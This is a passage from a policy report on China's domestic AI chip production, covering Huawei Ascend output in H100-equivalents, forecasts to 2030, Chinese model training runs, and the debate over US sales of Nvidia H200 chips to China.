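| Software for AI chips | Run leading Chinese models on CANN | Years behind CUDA | None essential |

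## How much computing power can China's own supply chain provide?

A country can carry out every step of chipmaking and still produce too few chips to matter. Huawei supplies most of China's domestic AI chips, so estimates of the computing power China can produce usually start with how many Ascend chips Huawei can finish in a year and how fast each one is.

### Huawei's output in 2026

Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1.5 million Ascend chips in 2026, half of them 950PRs, the version with slower memory. Dividing each chip's total processing performance (TPP) by the H100's 15,800 converts this output to H100-equivalents.

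Both versions of the Ascend 950 perform 1,000 trillion 8-bit operations per second. The 910C doesn't directly support 8-bit numbers, so its TPP is based on its 16-bit speed. Blablová and Rahman (2025) put that speed at about 754 trillion operations per second in *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute*.

Ascend 950: 1,000 × 8 = 8,000, and 8,000 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 0.51

Ascend 910C: 754 × 16 ≈ 12,060, and 12,060 ÷ 15,800 ≈ 0.76

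| Chip | Number made in 2026 | H100s per chip | H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ascend 950PR | 750,000 | 0.51 | 380,000 |
| Ascend 910C | 430,000 | 0.76 | 330,000 |
| Ascend 950DT | 320,000 | 0.51 | 160,000 |
| Total | 1,500,000 | | 870,000 |

Epoch AI's own total is 880,000, probably because it uses a slightly higher speed for the 910C. It expects Nvidia's 5.9 million chips to equal 23 million H100s. Huawei's share is therefore:

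880,000 ÷ 23,000,000 ≈ 3.8% of Nvidia's output

Nvidia makes about four times as many chips as Huawei, and its average chip is between six and seven times as fast. Neither company publishes all the numbers behind this estimate, and Epoch AI gives a range for each. Even at the ends of those ranges most favorable to Huawei, its share is only 6%.

Other Chinese companies, such as Cambricon, design AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei accounts for about 80% of Chinese AI compute production, which would make the national total about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, or just under 5% of Nvidia's output. Nvidia also has American competitors, so China's share of world production is smaller than that.

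China's own supply chain provides only part of the 880,000 H100-equivalents. The 910Cs and a quarter of the 950DTs, which together make up more than two-fifths of the total, use foreign memory. Chips with Chinese memory of any kind come to about 500,000, or 2.2% of Nvidia's output. Those with Chinese high-bandwidth memory (HBM) come to only about 120,000, or 0.5%.

### What H100-equivalents leave out

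The conversion uses peak speeds, which chips rarely reach in practice. *China's AI Chip Deficit*, McGuire's December 2025 analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations, cites DeepSeek researchers who found that a 910C performs about 60% as well as an H100, although its peak speed is 76% of the H100's. If all of Huawei's chips fell short by the same proportion, Huawei's output in 2026 would be about 3% of Nvidia's.

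Huawei compares better on memory bandwidth, which often limits how fast a chip can generate text. At 3.3 terabytes a second per H100, the combined bandwidth of Huawei's 1.5 million chips equals that of about 1.2 million H100s. Epoch AI's figures imply the equivalent of about 21 million for Nvidia, so Huawei's share would be between 5% and 6%. The headline figure therefore somewhat overstates the shortage of computing power for a Chinese company that mostly runs existing models, and may understate it for one that trains large models.

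Networking is harder to judge. A large training run splits the work across thousands of chips, which sit idle while they wait for data from each other. Nvidia's standard system connects 72 chips so that any of them can exchange data with any other at full speed. Huawei's CloudMatrix connects 384 in the same way, though each link carries less than half as much data. Huawei's newer SuperPoD, due at the end of 2026, joins 8,192 chips in racks of 64 and pods of 1,024, but chips in different pods share connections that can become congested.

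How well large systems make up for weaker chips depends on the model and the software. Many large models are mixtures of experts, which are divided into parts and use only a few of them for each token. Spreading the parts over thousands of chips gives the model more total memory, and most of the messages between chips are tiny, so slow links do less harm. Epoch AI thinks Huawei competes best with Nvidia in large systems, but it has seen too few results from real workloads to assume that these systems make up for weaker chips.

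### Forecasts to 2030

Epoch AI also estimates how much Huawei could produce with only Chinese HBM. It uses SemiAnalysis forecasts that CXMT will increase the wafers it uses for HBM from 30,000 a month at the end of 2026 to 100,000 at the end of 2028. It assumes that Huawei gets 75% of the resulting memory in 2026 and 65% in 2028, as other Chinese chip designers compete for it. XMC's output adds a tenth to CXMT's.

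The gap between Nvidia and Huawei is then the product of two ratios. One compares how much usable HBM each company has, and the other compares how much computing power each gets from a gigabyte of it:

2026: 73 × 2.7 ≈ 197

2028: 11 × 9.1 ≈ 100

Huawei's memory supply would grow much faster than Nvidia's, but Nvidia's chips would improve faster than Huawei's, so Nvidia's advantage in computing power per gigabyte would widen. Huawei's output from Chinese HBM would grow about eightfold in the two years to 2028, but only from 0.5% to 1% of Nvidia's output. In 2028 Huawei would make just under 1 million H100-equivalents and Nvidia nearly 100 million.

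This result depends heavily on how much memory Nvidia's Rubin Ultra will have, and nobody has made that chip yet. Epoch AI assumes 256 gigabytes, but early reports put it at about a terabyte, four times as much. If those reports are right, Nvidia could make only about a quarter as many chips with the same supply of HBM, and the gap in 2028 would be roughly 25 times instead of 100. Epoch AI puts the gap at more than 20 times even at the extremes of its ranges. Huawei's share would therefore probably be between 1% and 5%, and recent reports that Nvidia may use less memory per chip point to the lower end.

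Huawei could also narrow the gap by putting more logic in each chip for the same amount of memory, but then it might run short of wafers from SMIC. Epoch AI assumes that memory remains the main limit, so its figures for Huawei are too high if packaging or logic runs short first.

The 1% figure also leaves out chips like the 950PR. Huawei's published plans do not include another AI chip with such slow memory, but the 950PR has sold well, and Huawei's shortage of HBM gives it good reason to change its plans. Another 750,000 chips of that speed would raise Huawei's output in 2028 by about 380,000 H100-equivalents, but the total would still be below 2% of Nvidia's. Smuggled memory could in principle raise output more. Epoch AI calculates that ten times Huawei's domestic HBM supply would bring its output to 11% of Nvidia's, but that would require smuggling more than $40 billion worth of memory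 in a year.

Epoch AI offers only a rough, optimistic scenario for 2030. It assumes that Chinese companies process 2 million memory wafers a month and use 30% of them for HBM, 18 times as many as at the end of 2026, and that Huawei's main chip is eight times as fast as the 950. Annual production would then be 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents. That is 12% to 18% of what Nvidia might make in 2028, and Nvidia will presumably make more by 2030. But it is also more than half of Nvidia's entire output in 2026, and what a developer can train depends on the absolute number of chips it has.

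### Why forecasts disagree

McGuire's forecast came out a year before most of these figures were available, so part of it can already be checked against later estimates. He worked out Huawei's share of Nvidia's output under two sets of assumptions:

| | 2025 | 2026 | 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chips, median case | 400,000 | 1 million | 2 million |
| Chips, high case | 800,000 | 2 million | 4 million |
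| Share of Nvidia's computing power, high case | 5% | 4% | 2% |

In the median case, Huawei's share starts below 3% and falls to 1% by 2027. McGuire considered the high case very aggressive because its 2025 figure was double the highest public estimates he knew of. The US Commerce Department had expected China to make only 200,000 AI chips that year.

Epoch AI and SemiAnalysis both estimate that Huawei made about 800,000 chips in 2025, which matches the high case. Epoch AI's figure of 1.5 million for 2026 falls halfway between the two cases. The 2025 result is a reason to distrust low estimates of Chinese production, though much of the surprise came from stockpiled foreign dies and memory, which Huawei can use only once. The forecast of Huawei's share held up better than the forecast of its chip numbers. McGuire and Epoch AI both expect that share to stay small because Nvidia's output is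 growing so quickly.

More optimistic views of Chinese chips are often based on comparing the best Chinese chip with the best Western one. In 2025 Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, said of China, "We're very, very close." Huang was then lobbying for permission to sell more chips there, and his case was stronger if Huawei was a serious competitor. But Blablová and Rahman also found that the best Chinese chip had gone from about a tenth of the speed of the best Western one in 2018 to a third in 2025. McGuire, writing a few months later, put the gap at about five times, and Epoch AI puts it at nearly seven.

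All three can be right. The answer depends on which chips they compare and on the length of the numbers:

Nvidia B200 and Ascend 910C, 16-bit speed: 2,250 ÷ 754 ≈ 3

Nvidia B300 and Ascend 910C, highest TPP: 54,000 ÷ 12,060 ≈ 4.5

Nvidia B300 and Ascend 950, highest TPP: 54,000 ÷ 8,000 ≈ 6.8

The B300 gains a lot from working with 4-bit numbers, while the Ascend 950 has a lower rated speed than its predecessor, the 910C. McGuire saw this drop as a possible sign that SMIC was struggling to make good chips in quantity. Epoch AI gives much the same explanation, that Huawei chose smaller dies to get more working ones from each wafer.

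The comparison of single chips also doesn't show how many China can make. Someone who expects China to catch up soon has to assume that CXMT will expand faster than SemiAnalysis forecasts, that Huawei will find a good substitute for HBM, or that Nvidia will slow down. Nvidia is still well ahead even in Epoch AI's most optimistic scenario, which uses generous assumptions about memory.

*US signals tighter chip curbs as China advances domestic alternatives* (Tao, 2026), an article in the state newspaper *Global Times*, quotes a Chinese telecom expert who expects American models to keep their lead for "quite some time" because large training clusters cost so much. The expert also thinks China can match or beat the United States at making AI cheap and widely available, which depends more on running models than on training them.

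### Where Chinese companies get their computing power

Chinese companies have never relied on domestic chips alone. Nvidia had an estimated 55% of China's AI chip market in 2025, according to Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm cited in *China's AI chip crunch deepens after US curbs* (Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026). Blablová and Rahman write that about a million Nvidia chips entered China legally in 2024. Many were H20s, which have less than a sixth of the processing power of the H200 that Washington later approved for sale.

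Legal imports have since become much less certain. Nvidia has stopped shipping H200s to China, even though it has some of the US licences it needs. The Chinese government has also held up imports to push companies towards domestic chips. Kok and colleagues cite a Reuters report from early November that the government had withheld approval for about 600,000 H200s waiting in Hong Kong. An H200 has the same TPP as an H100, so these chips would provide about two-thirds as much computing power as all the AI chips Huawei will make in 2026.

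Some foreign chips also reach China despite the controls, in quantities that outsiders can only estimate roughly.

Data centres abroad supplied about 30% of the AI computing power available to Chinese companies before the November 2026 rule, according to Hutong. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, had projected that this rented capacity would reach about 1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026 and 2.8 million a year later. If the 30% share and the 1 million projection are about right, Chinese companies would have had roughly 3.3 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2026, including 2.3 million in China. OpenAI alone had about 1.7 million at the end of 2025.

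The projected growth in overseas rentals matters more than the existing capacity. Chinese companies expected to rent another 1.8 million H100-equivalents abroad in 2027, about twice Huawei's entire 2026 output. If the November rule blocks most of that, Chinese factories cannot replace it in a year. SMIC already runs at 98% of capacity, and Kok and colleagues report that buyers such as DeepSeek wait more than a year for the newest domestic chips.

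The rule affected projects outside China within days. Bankers paused work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre that would have served ByteDance, the owner of TikTok. At least two companies that build servers with Nvidia's chips suspended deliveries to South-east Asia. An analyst at Maybank told Kok and colleagues that start-ups such as Moonshot AI and MiniMax would suffer most, because they may have to rent computing power from their larger Chinese rivals.

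### Tencent and Alibaba after the November rule

Alibaba and Tencent, two of the largest Chinese buyers, reported their quarterly results in the same week as the rule. *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips* (Ganglani, 2026) describes what their executives told investors.

James Mitchell, Tencent's chief strategy officer, expected the controls to have no effect on its cloud business, which mainly runs existing models for customers and can do so on a "surprisingly limited number" of Chinese chips. But Martin Lau, the company's president, said that training the next version of Hunyuan, Tencent's own model, would take longer. "It sets everyone back in China," Lau said, though he also expected the controls to speed up the domestic chip industry.

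Tencent had been spending heavily to avoid such a delay. Its capital expenditure in the third quarter was 81.4 billion yuan ($12.2 billion), more than six times that of a year earlier. It had also paid for some computing power in advance, and 卫夕指北 (2026) reports in *小微日活3000万* that Tencent is now leaving some of those contracts. Even with this much money, Tencent could not get around the rule, which suggests that the shortage comes from a limited supply of chips and not from Chinese companies' unwillingness to pay for them.

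Alibaba runs a larger cloud business and expects its growth to slow. Revenue from AI and cloud services grew by 53% in the third quarter, but Eddie Wu, the chief executive, said growth could fall to between 30% and 45% before returning to 50% or more by 2028. Alibaba had planned to have more than 20 gigawatts of data centres around the world by 2032. According to TMTPost's *吴泳铭：建设超过20GW规模全球数据中心的目标可能下调*, Wu said the company might lower this target and spend somewhat less on construction, while investing more actively in Chinese chips and their supply chain.

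Alibaba expects T-Head, its own chip design company, to supply most of its additional AI computing power after 2027, according to Caixin's *阿里受芯片管制下调短期云业务增速预期 即时零售明显减亏* (2026). Wu told investors that current T-Head chips can train extremely large models. However, Alibaba plans to list T-Head on the Hong Kong stock exchange, so it has a strong interest in praising T-Head's products.

T-Head's growth will add less to China's total computing power than to Alibaba's, because T-Head competes with Huawei for the same limited supply of advanced logic and fast memory. Having more Chinese chip designers will help buyers find a chip that suits them, but the national total will rise only as fast as the factories expand.

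### Training large models on Chinese chips

Running a model on Chinese chips is now common, but training one on them is still fairly unusual. Blablová and Rahman looked at 130 notable Chinese language models from 2017 to 2024 and found that developers had trained over 90% of them on Western hardware. The first one reportedly trained entirely on Chinese chips, iFlytek's Spark 3.5, appeared in January 2024. As of mid-2025, the training runs Huawei had disclosed used only several thousand chips each.

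Meituan, best known for delivering food, went much further in June 2026 with LongCat-2.0. The *LongCat-2.0* model card describes a mixture-of-experts model with 1.6 trillion parameters (weights), about 48 billion of them active for each token. Meituan trained it on more than 35 trillion tokens and reports that it never had to return to an earlier version because of a failure. *China's Meituan says new AI model trained on domestic chips*, a Reuters story in The Standard, adds that the cluster had 50,000 Chinese chips, whose maker Meituan did not name. Trivium China's *Meituan trains trillion-parameter model on domestic chips* (2026) calls LongCat-2.0 the largest model so far to complete its training on Chinese-made chips.

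A common rule of thumb is that training takes about six operations for each active parameter and token:

6 × 48 billion × 35 trillion ≈ 10²⁵ operations

That is roughly what GPT-4 needed in 2023, and a tenth of the notification threshold in the revoked US executive order. LongCat-2.0 was nevertheless competitive. On SWE-bench Pro, a programming test, Meituan gives it a score of 59.5%, compared with 58.6% for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 69.2% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8.

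The run was probably not very efficient. Meituan says it took "millions of accelerator-days". If that means two million, or 40 days on 50,000 chips, each chip performed an average of 58 trillion useful operations per second, about 8% of the 910C's peak. An H100 running at 30% of its peak does about five times as much work per second. Meituan's chips may be slower than the 910C, and the rule of thumb leaves out some of the work of training on very long documents, so the true efficiency could be higher. Still, Meituan seems to have made up for weak chips or immature software by using many chips.

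China Telecom, a state-owned phone company, trained a model with 285 billion parameters, Xing 4.1 Preview, on a smaller cluster of 8,192 Ascend 910Cs and released it in early December 2026. The company used Huawei's MindSpore software instead of an American framework, and it increased training speed by 15% to 30% by adapting the model to the chips. This account comes from *Global Times*, as relayed by the South Korean news site iNews24. The cluster's rated peak speed equals that of about 6,200 H100s. At 30% of that speed, it would need about two months to perform 10²⁵ operations. *Global Times* also credits ByteDance with completing the main stage of training for its Seed-OSS model on Chinese chips.

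Adapting model training to Chinese chips takes a lot of work, even for small models. *JuZhou 1.0 Technical Report* (2026) describes training an image generator on 224 Chinese accelerators from Hygon, which together have about the arithmetic speed of 44 H100s. The developers needed substantial help from engineers at Sugon, the company that built the servers, and had to optimise important parts of the software for the chip. They sped up communication between the servers with InfiniBand, a networking technology whose leading supplier is Nvidia.

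These runs are better evidence about Chinese software and chip design than about Chinese factories, because a developer can train a model entirely on 910Cs and still depend on the foreign dies and memory inside them. But domestic training no longer routinely fails the way DeepSeek's attempt with R2 did, and the number of chips is now a bigger constraint. If Meituan's 50,000 chips were as fast as 910Cs, Huawei's output in 2026 would be enough for about 23 such clusters, with none left to run models.

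The shortage of computing power most affects the Chinese developers with the fewest chips. MiniMax's founder, Yan Junjie, said in December 2026 that it had been the greatest constraint on developing the company's M4 model, and he rated the result 50 out of 100.

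## Would selling China more chips slow the separation?

Chinese developers want more computing power than Chinese factories can supply, and Nvidia wants to sell them chips that would provide it. Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, has argued for years that such sales also serve American interests. If losing access to foreign chips pushes China to build its own, selling it more foreign chips should weaken that push.

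### The case for selling

Chinese developers who use Nvidia's chips write software for CUDA, which they would have to adapt and retest to move to Huawei's CANN. Sales may also take customers away from Huawei, leaving it with less money to expand and fewer users to find faults in its products. The revenue also pays for American research. In April 2026 Huang told an interviewer that conceding the Chinese market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026). He was more careful in an Associated Press interview quoted in *Nvidia's AI chip sales in China stall* (2026), where he said that national security comes first but that the United States should also compete and export as much as it can.

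Imports won't reduce Huawei's sales while buyers are queuing for its chips, as they are now. If Alibaba gets 100,000 Nvidia chips and leaves the queue, the next company moves up and Huawei sells as many as before. Huawei might have to charge less, which would make expansion less profitable, but its output depends mostly on how much memory and factory capacity it can get. Imports would hurt Huawei more in a few years if Chinese factories can then make more chips than buyers want.

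The software argument is stronger because it applies even during a shortage. When DeepSeek failed to train R2 on Ascend chips, it could go back to Nvidia. Without that option, it would have had to keep working on the problem with Huawei's engineers, and every later user of CANN would have benefited from the fixes.

### ITIF's $77 billion estimate

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank, tried in November 2025 to calculate what American chip companies would lose without China. ITIF's *Decoupling Risks* starts from China's demand for chips in 2024, which was $151.3 billion, and the American share of it, which was 50.7%. American companies spent 17.7% of their revenue on research that year. In the first year of full decoupling they would therefore lose:

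sales: $151.3 billion × 50.7% ≈ $77 billion

research: $77 billion × 17.7% ≈ $14 billion

The industry's research budget would fall from $56 billion to about $43 billion, and it would support over 80,000 fewer jobs. After five years, American companies would have 38% of the world market instead of 48%.

The $77 billion is everything American chip companies sold in China in 2024, including memory, sensors and the analogue chips in cars and appliances. Logic chips make up $26 billion of it, and AI chips are only part of that. ITIF calls full decoupling hypothetical and acknowledges that the real controls are much narrower. In the mildest of its other cases, Entity List restrictions cost American companies a tenth of their Chinese sales, or about $8 billion.

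The estimate is therefore a poor guide to the cost of restricting AI chips alone. A better guide is the $2.4 billion of licensed data-centre products that Nvidia sold to China in the quarter to 25 October 2026. At ITIF's rate, those sales would fund about $425 million of research.

ITIF also estimates who would gain the lost sales. It removes the American companies and divides their revenue among the rest in proportion to their existing shares:

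| Companies from | Gain in the first year |
|---|---|
| South Korea | $20.6 billion |
| European Union | $15.3 billion |
| Taiwan | $14.1 billion |
| Japan | $12.3 billion |
| Mainland China | $9.1 billion |
| Elsewhere | $5.3 billion |

Chinese companies get only 12% of what American companies lose. Most of the damage in the model is to America's position relative to its own allies, which matters but has little to do with whether China builds a separate supply chain.

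The division also assumes that Washington does not use the foreign direct product rule, so that Samsung or a European company can replace any American company that leaves. Washington does use the rule for AI chips, and few foreign companies can replace Nvidia in China. Huawei and its Chinese competitors therefore face less competition than the model implies, although their chip supply limits how many sales they can take over.

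ITIF calls its fixed research rate conservative because companies usually cut the share of revenue they spend on research when revenue falls. But its model also assumes that sales to other customers don't replace lost Chinese sales. McGuire notes in an analysis for the Council on Foreign Relations that Nvidia can barely keep up with American demand for AI chips. As long as that is true, most chips that Alibaba cannot buy will go to other customers, and Nvidia's research budget will lose little.

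### The case against selling

McGuire calculated what China would gain if Nvidia sold it 3 million H200s in 2026. Each counts as one H100-equivalent. McGuire's high case for Huawei, converted to the same unit, is:

2026: 1 million 910Cs × 0.76 + 1 million 950s × 0.51 ≈ 1.3 million

2027: 4 million 950s × 0.51 ≈ 2 million

Even on these generous assumptions, Huawei would not match the 3 million in a single year until 2028 or 2029. The hypothetical sale is more than three times Epoch AI's later estimate of Huawei's output in 2026. For Nvidia, the order would have been modest, at about 9% of the computing power McGuire expected the company to produce.

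If Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and ByteDance each put a quarter of the chips in one data centre, each centre would be almost three times as powerful as Colossus in Memphis, which McGuire considered the largest operating at the end of 2025. The companies could also start building large data centres abroad, where American cloud companies had no big Chinese competitor.

In return, the United States would get a few years of Chinese dependence on its chips. McGuire expects Huawei's first chip with more processing power than the H200, the Ascend 960, to be widely available in 2028. From then on, the United States would have to approve a better chip for each new Chinese generation to keep the same customers, while the H200s already sold kept working. Opponents of sales expect China to replace imports as soon as it can, however many chips it is allowed to buy. Their view is supported by the fact that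 China set up its state chip fund before the export controls began and developed its electric-vehicle industry without facing any such controls.

Much of the disagreement is about how close Huawei is to Nvidia. If Huawei is close, selling chips to China gives the country little that it would not soon have anyway, and may slow a serious rival. If Huawei is far behind, selling adds a great deal of computing power, and there is no serious rival to slow. Huawei's output is around 4% of Nvidia's, which suggests that it is far behind and will remain so for at least the next few years.

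Washington cannot easily escape this trade-off by selling weaker chips. The H20, which Nvidia designed for China, has about a fifth of the Ascend 910C's processing power. Because it is so weak, it adds little to what China can train, but it also gives developers of large models little reason to stay with Nvidia. Any chip good enough to keep them from switching will also help them train better models.

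### What happened to the H20 and the H200

In April 2025 the Trump administration stopped sales of Nvidia's H20 to China by requiring a licence, and in July it agreed to let them resume. Beijing then blocked the imports. On 8 December the administration announced that it would approve sales of the much more powerful H200, and the January 2026 rule set out the conditions. Nvidia would bring the chips from Taiwan to the United States, where the government collected a 25% tariff, and then ship them to China.

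By May, Washington had approved about ten Chinese buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance. *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* (James, 2026) puts each company's allowance at up to 100,000 chips, which would make about a million in all. But in July Jeffrey Kessler, a senior Commerce Department official, told Congress that only a "very small quantity" had reached the mainland or Hong Kong (Quaggin, 2026, *US says Nvidia’s H200 exports to China remain ‘trivial’ despite approvals*).

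Beijing was holding up the H200s. Each purchase needed approval from the National Development and Reform Commission, the Chinese government's planning agency, according to Tom's Hardware's *First Nvidia H200 shipments reach China*. ByteDance and Tencent each received their first 10,000 or so in August. Regulators wanted companies to keep most of the rest in Hong Kong, which doesn't have the electricity to run them. About 600,000 H200s were there in early November, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia chips pile up in Hong Kong as China withholds import approval* (2026).

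On 17 November, Colette Kress, who was running Nvidia in Huang's absence, told investors that the company was "no longer shipping" licensed chips of the H200's generation to China and had left them out of its forecast. She gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). The announcement came a day after Washington published its rule on renting chips abroad, and Nvidia's board had just set up a committee to oversee export controls and national security.

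The number of H200s that China can import lawfully is therefore the smallest of three quantities:

lawful imports = min(what Washington licenses, what Beijing admits, what Nvidia ships)

The US limit on H200s for China was about a million, but Beijing's own limit was probably below 200,000, the upper figure The Information gave in July for Beijing's total approvals. For most of 2026, then, a higher US limit would not have put any more H200s into mainland data centres. Those who favour selling assume the United States can choose to keep China dependent on American chips, but in 2026 Beijing decided how much dependence to accept.

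### Was Beijing bargaining?

McGuire argued in December 2025 that Beijing's refusal of the H20 was almost certainly a negotiating tactic. Chinese factories were making so few AI chips that any import would have helped. Either the government did not understand how severe the shortage was, which McGuire thought unlikely, or it was holding out for something better.

If Beijing was restricting chip imports as a bargaining tactic, it should have relaxed once Washington offered the H200. But it took eight months to admit the first 20,000 or so, and then left 30 times as many in Hong Kong. The bargaining explanation holds only if Beijing was now holding out for a Blackwell chip, which Trump had declined to sell. That is possible, but it would have meant keeping chips from Chinese companies that were short of computing power.

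Beijing's rationing of the H200s better fits a policy of protecting domestic chipmakers. Officials told Alibaba, ByteDance and DeepSeek that they could get limited numbers for training models and should prefer Chinese processors for running them. Chinese chips are weakest at training, so Beijing was admitting foreign chips where it lacked a good substitute and reserving the rest of the market for Huawei and its Chinese competitors. It had already shut another American company out of part of its market in 2023, when it banned Micron's products from critical infrastructure. ITIF reports that Micron now intends to stop supplying server chips to China.

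Beijing also had reason to worry about being cut off. Washington had already stopped one Nvidia chip without warning, and a company that built its data centres around the H200 would have been exposed to Nvidia's halt in November. In Clayton and colleagues' economic model of coercion, governments limit imports to avoid that kind of exposure. Protecting Huawei would lead to the same policy, and nothing published so far distinguishes the two motives. McGuire may still have been right about the H20, since a better offer followed the refusal.

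Chinese companies want to buy far more Nvidia chips than their government wants them to. By the end of October, a server with eight H200s cost more than 6 million yuan on the unofficial market, about three times its price a year earlier. ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent have ordered over three million RTX PRO 5500s, workstation cards that Nvidia can sell to China without breaching export controls, according to Reuters' *ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent place over US$35 billion worth of Nvidia chip orders* (2026).

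Those orders probably overstate demand. One of Reuters' sources said Nvidia had warned that it might deliver only 5% to 10% of what customers asked for, and a buyer that expects to receive a tenth of its order has good reason to order ten times what it needs. But even a tenth of the orders would be 300,000 cards, at about $11,400 each.

### How much of the Chinese market does Nvidia still have?

Huang says Nvidia's share of China's AI chip market has fallen from about 95% before the controls to zero. Hutong Research estimates Nvidia's share at 55% for 2025. The market research firm IDC puts it at 34% for the first half of 2026, with Huawei at 28% (TechNode, *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%*, 2026). TrendForce expects Nvidia and AMD together to end the year with 10% (MPAK, *Китайские компании почти полностью вытеснили AMD и Nvidia*, August 2026).

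Some of these figures differ because they cover different periods, and Nvidia's share was falling. IDC's figures also fit *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training* (Li, 2026), because Huawei and the four next-largest Chinese makers add up to 47% in IDC's count, and the six others it tracks could bring the total above 50%.

The gap between 34% and zero has more to do with what counts as a sale. Huang seems to mean the data-centre chips that Nvidia itself can sell to Chinese customers under the controls. IDC counted 678,000 Nvidia chips in the first half of 2026, down 44% from a year earlier, according to 凤凰网's *英伟达中国数据中心AI芯片市场份额降至34% 出货量同比降44%* (2026). Few of these can have been licensed H200s, because Kessler said in July that hardly any had shipped. They may be H20s, other cut-down products or chips that came through intermediaries. IDC does not say which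 products it counted, or whether they include the B200 and B300, which Nvidia is not allowed to sell to China.

What they were matters a great deal, because IDC's shares count chips and not computing power. In H100-equivalents, the extremes are:

If all were H20s: 678,000 × 0.15 ≈ 100,000

If all were B300s: 678,000 × 3.4 ≈ 2.3 million

At the average speed of its 2026 output, Huawei's 572,000 chips count as about 340,000. Nvidia could therefore have supplied less than a third as much computing power as Huawei in those six months, or nearly seven times as much.

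TrendForce's 10% must also measure something different. Even if Nvidia sold nothing in China in the second half of the year, its 678,000 chips would be 10% of the annual total only if Chinese buyers took 4.8 million chips from other suppliers in those six months, after taking about 2 million from all suppliers in the first half. TrendForce may be leaving out unofficial imports or less powerful cards. IDC's figure is useful for judging how many customers Huawei has gained, but none of these shares measures how much Chinese developers still depend on Nvidia to train their best models.

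### Selling chips but not the machines

The United States could sell China AI chips while still restricting the equipment to make them, the combination least favourable to Huawei. American policy has roughly matched this on paper since January 2026, with H200s available under licence and the equipment controls still in force. But so few H200s reached the mainland that the year is hardly a test of this approach.

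Selling China more chips would do little to weaken the incentive to build Chinese chipmaking machines, though, because Chinese toolmakers would keep their guaranteed customers. A separate supply chain depends most on those machines.

The policy also has to offset the computing power that the sales give China. If Washington sold China a million H200s, Huawei's later output would have to fall by a million H100-equivalents to offset them, which is more than Huawei will make in all of 2026. A reduction that large seems unlikely while Huawei's customers are queuing for chips. Someone who cares more about keeping leverage over China than about its total computing power could still favor the sale, but chips provide little leverage once China has received them.

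### Selling on conditions

Sellers can attach conditions to change that. Location checks, which the Chip Security Act would require in some form, show a seller roughly where a chip is. They would be most useful against smuggling, because they could reveal that a chip supposed to be in Malaysia is in Shenzhen. For an H200 that Alibaba bought lawfully and installed in its own data centre, the check would confirm the chip's location but not reveal what Alibaba was training, and the chip would keep working if relations broke down. Beijing might also trust a chip with a tracking feature less than the H200s it is already holding back.

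Letting Chinese companies rent chips but not own them would give the United States much more control. The data centre's operator knows who the customer is and can end the service within a day. The customer remains dependent for as long as it rents. Rentals also avoid Beijing's import approvals, which may be one reason rentals grew much faster than H200 deliveries. The H200s that Beijing was reportedly willing to admit would have made up at most about 6% of Chinese companies' AI computing power, compared with about 30% for data centres abroad.

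Renting chips abroad to Chinese companies has the same immediate drawback as selling them, since a model trained in Malaysia is as good as one trained in Beijing. It also gives Washington leverage that is hard to use more than once. Judging by what Tencent and Alibaba told investors after Washington restricted rentals in November, Chinese companies had clearly come to depend on them. Tan Kong Yam, an economist in Singapore, told Kok and colleagues that the lesson for China was not to rely on "the goodwill of individual American corporate leaders". Even if Washington relaxed the rule next year, a Chinese company signing a new lease abroad would have to allow for the risk of losing access again.

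## What do the two countries lose when they depend on each other less?

Two rivals that trade can each hurt the other by stopping. If they trade less, each loses some bargaining leverage and some knowledge of the other's capacity, and each has less to lose from a rupture. Losing leverage and information plainly harms a country. Whether having less to lose makes war more likely is much more contested, and for chips the dispute is mainly about Taiwan.

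### How trade becomes power

In *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945), the economist Albert Hirschman described two ways in which trade adds to a country's power, using Nazi Germany's trade with its smaller neighbours as his main example. The supply effect is that imports provide goods the country needs, including goods for war. The influence effect is that partners who need the trade may make concessions to keep it going. According to the economic historian Eichengreen, economists rarely cited the book at first, but it has returned to favour now that governments openly use trade in this way.

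When Nvidia sells chips to China, China gets more chips and the United States gains influence. Supporters of a sale can therefore describe it as leverage, while opponents describe it as a gift to China.

The seller also has something to lose. In early 2023 the Atlantic Council's *United States–China semiconductor standoff* reported that Qualcomm, Qorvo, Texas Instruments and Broadcom each earned about half their revenue in mainland China. What matters for bargaining is therefore the difference between two losses:

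influence = what the other country would lose − what your own would lose

Robert Keohane and Joseph Nye built on this asymmetry in *Power and Interdependence* (1977). They also distinguished sensitivity, the harm a cut-off does before a country has had time to respond, from vulnerability, the harm that remains after the country has found other suppliers, redesigned its products or built its own factories.

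Tencent delayed training its next model after Washington restricted rentals in November 2026, which is an example of sensitivity. China's vulnerability depends on how many chips its own factories can supply in a few years, and it remains high because Huawei's output is around 4% of Nvidia's. American manufacturers are in a similar position with rare earths. A car factory can run out of magnets within weeks, but the lasting damage depends on how long it takes to build refineries outside China. Decoupling mostly reduces vulnerability, and each government is trying to reduce its own before the other does.

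Farrell and Newman (2019), in *Weaponised interdependence*, look at whole networks instead of pairs of countries. Many global networks have a few hubs that almost everyone uses, because using the same one as everybody else is cheaper. A government with authority over a hub, and with suitable laws and agencies, can collect information about what passes through it (the panopticon effect) or bar others from using it (the chokepoint effect). The United States and its allies could do both with SWIFT, the messaging system for international bank payments. The United States could also monitor internet traffic, but it had no legal means of making American companies cut other countries off.

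In chipmaking, TSMC and ASML are hubs, and the foreign direct product rule provides the legal means to use them as leverage. Keohane and Nye expected such imbalances to shrink as more hubs appeared. Farrell and Newman expected them to last, because newcomers do better by joining an existing hub. TSMC's share of the foundry market fits Farrell and Newman's view. But they also warned that states stay in a network only while the benefits outweigh the drawbacks. Their example was ZTE, a Chinese telecoms company that Washington cut off from its suppliers in 2018. The ban appears to have led the Chinese government to reconsider its reliance on foreign chipmakers four years before the countrywide controls.

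### China's mineral controls

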